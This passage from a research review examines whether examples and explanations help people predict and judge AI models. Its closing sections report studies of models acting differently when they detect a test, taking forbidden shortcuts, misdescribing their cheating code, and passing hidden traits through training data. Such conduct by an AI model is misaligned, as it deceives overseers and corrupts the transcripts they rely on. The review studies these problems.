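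Van der Waa and colleagues also report small, non-significant improvements in the number of correct decisions. People could have made these gains without getting better at judging the advice. Suppose the system is right two thirds of the time and explanations lead people to follow 30 more pieces of its advice, regardless of quality. About 20 of those will be right and 10 wrong. Because there are only two doses to choose from, people will make about 10 more correct decisions overall. If the system were wrong two thirds of the time, they would make about 10 fewer.

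### Clear cases and ambiguous ones

An auditor usually has time for only a few cases, so their trust in a model may depend on which ones they see. In *Caution to the Exemplars*, Leemann, Rong and colleagues (2023) tested this with 320 people, using images and tabular data. An example counted as ambiguous if human raters disagreed about its correct label.

Unambiguous examples increased people's trust when the model's explanations were plausible. When the explanations were highly implausible, unambiguous examples helped people notice and reduced their trust. For example, if a photograph obviously shows a dog, an explanation that highlights the dog's head looks sensible, and one that highlights a patch of sky looks absurd. If people can't agree whether the animal is a dog or a wolf, it is harder to tell which part of the image the model should have used.

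Clear cases therefore seem better for catching a very bad explanation, but they can also make a model with passable explanations look more trustworthy than difficult cases would, so whoever selects the cases can influence how much an auditor trusts the model. The effect also depended on whether the data were images or tables, so there is no simple rule for which cases to show.

### Familiar and unfamiliar digits

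How clear a case is also depends on the person judging it. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) showed 96 English speakers how a neural network had classified handwritten digits. Half of the digits were familiar, such as 3 and 5, and half were numerals in Kannada, a script used in southern India. Each digit appeared beside its three nearest neighbours from the training data. Participants first saw a printed version of every numeral, then rated whether each classification was correct.

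Participants recognised 77% of the network's errors on familiar digits but only 43% on Kannada numerals. They also accepted nearly all the correct classifications of familiar digits and 90% of those of Kannada numerals. Someone who doesn't know a script can check whether the neighbours look similar to the digit in question, and the neighbours usually do, because the method selects them for similarity. But that person doesn't know how much a numeral can vary before it becomes a different one.

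The network was wrong on 43% of the cases in the experiment but only about 4% of the time in general. The next table applies participants' rates to 1,000 ordinary cases, assuming they would behave the same way if errors were rare.

| | Familiar digits | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 40 | 31 | 17 |
| Correct classifications rejected, out of 960 | 3 | 95 |

People would nearly always be right to overrule the network on familiar digits, but on Kannada numerals they would be wrong to do so about 85% of the time and would do better to accept all its answers.

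The experiment had no group without examples, so it can't show whether the neighbours helped or harmed people. Ford and Keane describe earlier experiments by Kenny and colleagues that included such a group and used familiar digits. In those experiments, people who saw neighbours still recognised the network's errors but considered them less serious.

People may also be more receptive to examples when they lack expertise. In Yang and colleagues' study, participants preferred helpful examples to random or misleading ones more strongly when the categories were unfamiliar. People may pay more attention to examples when they have no view of their own, but that is also when they are least able to notice that the examples support a wrong answer.

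### People near railway tracks

Similar cases can also show that a model gives the right answer for a bad reason, which would be grounds for distrusting it elsewhere. *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) tested whether people notice such bad reasons. Its 59 participants saw photographs of trespassers near railway tracks, each with a simulated AI's verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous". Five more photographs showed scenes that the AI supposedly treated as similar.

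If all five photographs showed someone equally close to the tracks, this suggested that the AI used distance. If the distances varied, the AI apparently ignored distance, a serious flaw in a system that judges danger. The background was irrelevant to danger, so it should have varied. If it was the same in all five, this suggested that the AI relied on the location and might fail elsewhere.

Participants rated how well the AI had done its job on a scale from 0 to 100:

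| Feature | Same in all five photographs | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| What the person was doing | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

People marked the AI down when it seemed to ignore something relevant, but not when it used something irrelevant. This was despite a training video that had warned them that photographs could be too similar and explained why this was a problem. Only five of the 59 people clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred identical ones and 40 had no clear preference.

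When the distances varied, participants even gave the AI higher ratings if the background stayed the same, although it was then apparently recognising the place and ignoring how close people were to the tracks.

Müller and Klausing suggest that people answered an easier question than the one they were asked. They may have judged whether each feature mattered to danger, rather than whether the AI had used it, and disregarded the background because it didn't matter to danger. This resembles belief projection. Müller's earlier study, *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), found a related problem. People rated the AI just as low when it appeared to use a general concept, such as "being on the tracks", as when it consistently got the person's action wrong.

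This is a problem for teaching with examples, because the standard way to show that a feature doesn't matter is to vary it, as with the approved applicants who differed in marital status and car ownership. The railway participants had the same kind of evidence but didn't seem to use it. However, they were rating the AI, and they might have done better if the researchers had asked them directly which features it used. Explanations of a real model would be harder to read than these, since the model might rely on something like sunny weather without the same scene ever appearing twice.

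### Feeling informed and being informed

People seem to be poor judges of how well they understand a model. In van der Waa and colleagues' first experiment, people's ratings of their own understanding had almost no correlation (−.007) with their success at predicting the advice. In the second, people who thought they could tell when the advice was correct did not make significantly better decisions (*r* = .146). Each experiment had only 45 people, so it could have missed a modest correlation, as could Hase and Bansal's comparison of ratings and predictions.

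Participants also misjudged the system's overall accuracy. On average, they estimated it at 75% in both experiments, although the system was always right in the first and right two thirds of the time in the second. Those in the second experiment had received feedback on 18 decisions, so they had some evidence of its accuracy.

In Ford and Keane's study, people missed far more errors on Kannada numerals than on familiar digits, but their trust in the system did not change significantly. They rated the neighbours shown with the Kannada errors 3.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 3.5 for those shown with errors on familiar digits. Someone relying on these ratings would conclude that the examples worked about equally well in both cases.

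*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who said they relied more on an AI also followed its recommendations more often (*r* = .425). Reported reliance was higher among people who made more use of the AI's explanations and lower among those who made more use of the underlying evidence. These are correlations, so checking the evidence may make people more cautious, or cautious people may be more likely to check.

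*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) directly measured people's reliance on advice, using explanations in words. The explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People overruled wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference easily explained by chance. The improvement therefore came from people accepting more of the correct advice. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped them tell good advice from bad.

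## Examples and language models

The classifiers in the earlier experiments each did one job and chose from a short list of labels. A language model writes open-ended text and can do many different tasks, such as translating a contract, fixing a program or suggesting a recipe. Two good answers to the same request rarely have the same wording, so people can realistically predict a model's exact output only for questions with short answers. People usually want to know something less specific, such as whether the model will get a task right.

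People trying a chatbot for the first time also produce their own examples instead of seeing a set chosen to teach them. They ask a few questions about whatever is on their mind, look at the answers, and decide what else to use the chatbot for.

### From one answer to the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people use a language model's answer to one question to predict its answer to another. Respondents first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The survey never named a model, so the estimates reflect what people expected of language models in general. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, ranging from law and literature to logic puzzles, and the final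 data set contains 18,972 before-and-after judgements.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model answer one didn't change people's estimates of how it would do on the other. Seeing it answer a question about a television sitcom, for example, has little effect on what people expect of its arithmetic. To avoid collecting thousands of responses that showed no change, Vafa and colleagues ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and they mostly used such pairs in the next stage.

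Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, BERT identified which was which 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a baseline that used only whether the model's earlier answer was right. So people generalise in regular ways. According to BERT's predictions, they are more likely to revise an estimate after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). For example, if a model correctly answers an easy question about colours, people hardly change their estimate of how it will do on a hard chemistry question, but if it gets the easy question wrong, they lower that estimate.

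This is a sensible way to judge a student, but language models can fail where a student wouldn't. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, worked out an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of football players swapping positions in one question but lost track in another with almost the same wording. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

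As a result, a more capable model can give worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. Someone who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all three kinds of question. If they ask equal numbers of each, a third of the answers will be wrong. The same person might ask the first model only arithmetic questions and get no wrong answers. Vafa and colleagues proved that whenever one model correctly answers every question that another does, some pattern of use can make the more capable model perform worse, provided neither model is always right or always wrong.

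### Are better models more misleading?

To see whether this happens with real models, they compared people's expectations with the actual answers of eight language models. The score for one question is

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

where *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, *b* is the person's confidence that it will, and *α* is how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. A person with a given *α* should rely on the model only if their confidence is at least *α*/(1 + *α*), so *α* = 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50% and *α* = 99 to one of 99%. The average is then divided by the highest score possible for that model. Four of the eight models scored as follows:

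| Threshold | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best at the 50% and 90% thresholds and worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

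The reversal is small, however. At *α* = 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the model on the questions it gets wrong. On those questions, people were about 61% confident in Alpaca and only one or two percentage points more confident in GPT-4. Because the score is divided by the highest possible score, making fewer mistakes also does little to raise GPT-4's result. The confidence levels are BERT's estimates for 500 sampled pairs of questions, not direct measurements.

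The scores also mainly reflect what people believed before they saw an answer, because these pairs were random and most random pairs don't change anyone's mind. Someone who was 62% confident whatever they had seen would score 0.57 at the 50% threshold with a model that is right 80% of the time, about the same as GPT-4's score. The survey is therefore better evidence than this comparison of how people learn from an example.

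All the models are now old, and people have had two more years to learn what language models are bad at. Vafa and colleagues expected people's generalisations to change with experience and recommended repeating the survey over time. They showed people only one answer at a time, whereas real users see dozens.

### When the model explains itself

Unlike a photograph classifier, a language model can be asked to explain its answers in words. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether these explanations help people predict what the model will answer next. Their 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, the answer of a "robot" (GPT-4) and a follow-up question, then predicted the robot's answer to the follow-up. In a second phase, they could also read the robot's explanation for its first answer.

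They predicted 61.4% of the answers correctly before seeing explanations and 63.4% afterwards. The difference is about 14 answers out of 700, which could well be chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

The 61.4% is the more interesting figure here, because it shows how far people got with a single example of the model's behaviour plus whatever they already believed. It varied enormously with the kind of follow-up:

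| How the follow-up differed from the original question | Before explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| A quantity word changed, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| A related term replaced the key term | 76% | 80% |
| Extra facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Rewritten freely by a language model (average of three sets) | 53% | 53% |
| An assumption behind the question reversed | 36% | 40% |

Many participants assumed that the robot would give the same answer again. This assumption works well when the follow-up is nearly a paraphrase and badly when it changes something important. In the last row, people would have scored 64% before the explanations if they had reversed every answer. A researcher could therefore make people look good or bad at predicting GPT-4 just by choosing the follow-ups.

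Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that the model also applied to the follow-up question. Others were persuasive but uninformative. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The participant concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger, but the comparison wasn't enough to predict the model's answer.

Examples of what a model has done may be a better guide to its behaviour than its descriptions of itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares ways of predicting a language model's behaviour, including its sycophancy and its tendency to game its rewards. Predictions based on the model's reports about itself scored 0.04 on average. An analyst who saw examples of the model's measured behaviour scored 0.28, and the model itself, given the same examples, scored 0.19. But predictions based on the average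 behaviour of other models scored much higher, at 0.53. Someone who already knows how language models tend to behave may therefore gain little from a few examples of a particular one.

### Training documents as examples

Another option is to show people any training documents that strongly influenced a language model's answer. These are the influential cases described in the first section. Methods for estimating influence rank the whole training set, but a person will read perhaps five or ten documents, so somebody has to decide which ones to show. The obvious choice is the documents ranked highest.

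Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, introduced a way to score such a selection without retraining the model. Every document pulls the model's parameters in some direction during training. If the selected documents really account for an answer, a mixture of their pulls should roughly reproduce the pull of the case being explained:

score = average ‖*g*‖² / average ‖*g* − Σ *t*ᵢ*g*ᵢ‖²

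Here *g* is the pull of the case, *g*ᵢ is the pull of document *i*, and *t*ᵢ is that document's weight in the mixture. The weights can't be negative and must add to 1, so a reader can treat them as shares. Schoenegger and Roth give the score in decibels. At 0 dB the mixture is no better than leaving the documents out, and each further 10 dB means the squared error is ten times smaller.

A model with only two parameters shows what the score rewards. Suppose the case pulls by (1, 1).

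| Pulls of the two selected documents | Closest mixture | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 6 dB |
| (1, 0) twice | (1, 0) | 3 dB |
| (0.1, −0.1) twice | (0.1, −0.1) | about 0 dB |
| (10, 0) twice | (10, 0) | −16 dB |

Two documents that complement each other score higher than two that have the same content. Documents with almost no pull score about zero, while those with a very large pull score very badly, because the weights must add up to 1 and so the pull can't be scaled down.

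The real experiment used three small language models, 1,000 test cases and about 87,000 training documents. Two of the ranking methods estimated influence from gradients, which are the pulls described above. The third, BM25, ignored the model and ranked documents by the words they shared with the test case. With ten documents per case, the average scores were:

| Documents selected | Gradient-based rankings | Shared words |
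|---|---|---|
| Top ten | −22.9 and −22.3 dB | +22.2 dB |
| Ten at random | −2.6 dB | −2.6 dB |
| Bottom ten | −0.1 dB | −1.0 dB |

For the gradient-based methods, the top-ranked documents were much worse than random ones, and only the least influential documents beat random selection. Schoenegger and Roth argue that this makes sense if the aim is to support the model's answer, because removing the least influential documents would disturb that answer least. The two-parameter example suggests an explanation less favorable to these methods. Documents with almost no pull would score just below zero, so the bottom ten may have beaten random selection because they contributed almost nothing. The top ten may have done badly because they included outliers with very large pulls, a known weakness of influence rankings.

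Schoenegger and Roth also tried choosing documents from the top 100 that covered the others well and repeated each other less. This raised the scores of the gradient-based methods by at most 3 or 4 dB, leaving them still far below random. Combining this approach with shared words raised the score from 22 to 30 dB.

To check the score, they trained the models for one step on the selected documents and tested whether this made the original answer more likely than a step on random documents did. The score's correlation with this effect was only 0.09 across all selections, but 0.58 among those above 0 dB. The score therefore seems useful for recognising good selections but of little use for comparing bad ones.

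The high scores for shared words don't show that those documents caused the answer. Schoenegger and Roth acknowledge that documents resembling the test case may have had little influence during training. They also didn't show any documents to people. A user may find it easy to relate the answer to a document that looks like their question, and could easily mistake that resemblance for evidence that the document influenced the model.

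### Language models as the learners

Some researchers use language models in place of human learners. In *ConSim*, a language model receives a description of a classification task and texts with a classifier's outputs, then predicts the classifier's outputs for new texts. In some conditions it also receives "concepts", such as lists of words that summarise what the classifier has learned. The researchers ran 24,560 experimental settings with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for about $7.

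The researchers wanted to find out which method of extracting concepts is most useful. One method came first with GPT-4o-mini and with both Gemini models they tried, while two others ranked below showing no explanation. But in the ordinary version of the test, where the categories had their real names, no condition was clearly better than any other, including those in which the simulator saw no examples of the classifier's outputs. The researchers suspected that GPT-4o-mini was ignoring the explanations and classifying the texts itself.

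Poché and colleagues replicated the experiment with newer simulators and found more evidence for this suspicion. Simulators could score above 70% when given only the task and the category names. On a set of film reviews, their predictions matched the true labels nearly 100% of the time regardless of what other information they were given, which is an example of belief projection.

Even the quality of the explanation made little difference. To explain when the classifier labels a biography "dentist", one method gave words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another gave "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against the label. The average score was 71.2% with either method. Telling the simulator explicitly that its job was to imitate another model generally lowered its scores. Explanations made the clearest difference on a data set of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance,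 where the simulator couldn't rely on prior knowledge for the answer.

*ConSim* had tried to prevent this shortcut by hiding the category names, so that "surgeon" became "Class_0". The simulator then has to work out what each label means from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates a different shortcut. They invented an explanation that just names the category, such as "surgeon" for Class_0. It reveals nothing about how the classifier decides, but it beat every real method. Once the simulator knows which label means "surgeon", it can go back to classifying the biographies itself.

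Even if the names were also hidden in the explanations, words like "scalpel" would still reveal the category. Examples have the same weakness, because a surgeon's biography labelled Class_0 strongly hints at what Class_0 means. Poché and colleagues recommend including the useless explanation as a baseline, testing more of the classifier's errors, and using tasks that the simulator can't already solve. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so stronger models might behave differently. A stronger model would also be better at solving the task by itself, which could make it more likely to use the shortcut.

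### Do the stand-ins agree with people?

These results matter only if we can learn something about human learners from the simulators. *ConSim* acknowledges that there is no proof that people would rank the explanations in the same order.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, adapted five published studies of explanations, gave them to 14 language models, and checked whether the models put the experimental conditions in the same order as people had. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation averaged 0.65 and ranged from 0.31 to 0.88 across the models.

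Two of the five studies are closely related to explanation by example. In one, people classified incomes with an AI's help, and did best when its advice came with the two most similar past cases. For all 14 models, the order of the conditions correlated positively with the human order. In the other, people learned to predict the output of a formula for blood alcohol. Those who saw counterfactuals got 63.6% right, those who saw causal explanations 61.4%, and those who saw neither 59.0%. The models were tested on an invented formula so that they couldn't rely on memory, and eight of them reproduced this order exactly.

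These results are less impressive than they sound, because each study had only three conditions. A random order would correlate positively with the human order half the time and match it exactly one time in six. The models still did clearly better than that, but they probably make similar mistakes, so they don't count as 14 independent tests. The human order is also uncertain when conditions are only two points apart, but the analysis treats it as fixed.

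Kenny and colleagues had the same problem with text as *ConSim*. In a version of the income study that used short biographies, the models did so well without explanations that adding them could help only a little. The researchers left this version out of their main results and advise caution with text classification.

They also aim only to reproduce rankings, and there is good reason not to expect more. When Hong and Roth gave their prediction task to two language models, explanations raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points for the stronger model and 30 for the weaker one, compared with two for people. Some of the models' gain may come from a difference in the task, since they could decline to guess. But on the questions that people had also answered, the language model made the same prediction as a person only about 60% of the time, and random guessing would produce 50% agreement.

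Similar doubts have come up in psychology. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that when moral scenarios were reworded, models that had answered much as people did no longer did so consistently. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) points out that a published scenario may have been in a model's training data, so agreement with people on that scenario doesn't show whether the model would agree with them on a new one. It cites a review of 53 studies, only one of which compared models with people on new scenarios.

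When choosing examples, it seems reasonable to use simulators only as Kenny and colleagues suggest, to narrow a long list of methods to a few worth testing on people. A simulator's score can't show how much a person would learn, and if the simulator already knows the task, the score may not show which examples are better either.

### Numbers that carry a preference

Machines can also learn things from examples that people can't. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a language model an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They trained another model on these numbers, which contained no references to cats. When asked about its favourite animal, the second model sometimes chose cats too, with answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

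The effect appeared reliably with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-class models, and also with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Later work found it in a small Gemma model. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added parameters, so the effect may not occur with every kind of training.

A person couldn't tell from the number sequences, such as "845, 778, 982", that the model that wrote them prefers cats, even after reading a thousand more. Asking the model for its favourite animal would reveal the preference at once. But someone who hasn't thought of a trait won't know to ask about it, and may look only at outputs in which they can't see it. Finding nothing suspicious in a set of training examples also doesn't guarantee that a model trained on them will be free of the trait.

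In machine teaching, how good a set of examples is depends on the learner, and this is an extreme case. The numbers worked as a teaching set for another network, much like the private codes that Milli and colleagues had to prevent when they trained networks to teach each other.

### Transcripts from tests

Much of what outsiders know about a new language model comes from transcripts of tests. The UK AI Security Institute examines models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Transcripts are a poor sample of a model's behaviour if the model can tell it is being tested and acts differently when it isn't.

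There are signs that this happens. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the report that Anthropic published with its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge then scored each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But as cheema points out, the report gives little or no information about how the model's behaviour changed. It might behave better in tests or merely differently, so a reader can't correct for the effect.

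In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the closely related Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into taking a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with an extra line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The same line made hardly any difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

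Suppose we explained Fable 5.2 to people by showing them ten transcripts of this task. If the transcripts came from runs with the extra line, 48% of people would see no shortcuts, compared with fewer than 2% if they came from runs without it. Showing more transcripts with the line would only make people more certain of the wrong shortcut rate.

These results come from one task, chosen because it had shown the most informative change in earlier work, and peralice calls them very tentative. Telling a model that it is being tested also differs from the model working that out for itself. Examples from ordinary use would avoid some of the problem, if the developer has them and can share them without exposing users' conversations.

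Even representative transcripts need checking. An automatic grader marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating. In these runs, the model's description of its solution used slightly different numbers from the code it had written, and the difference mattered. When peralice first skimmed the runs, the model looked honest and the grader seemed wrong; the mismatch became clear only on a closer look. Anyone who read only the model's descriptions would have thought it hadn't cheated.
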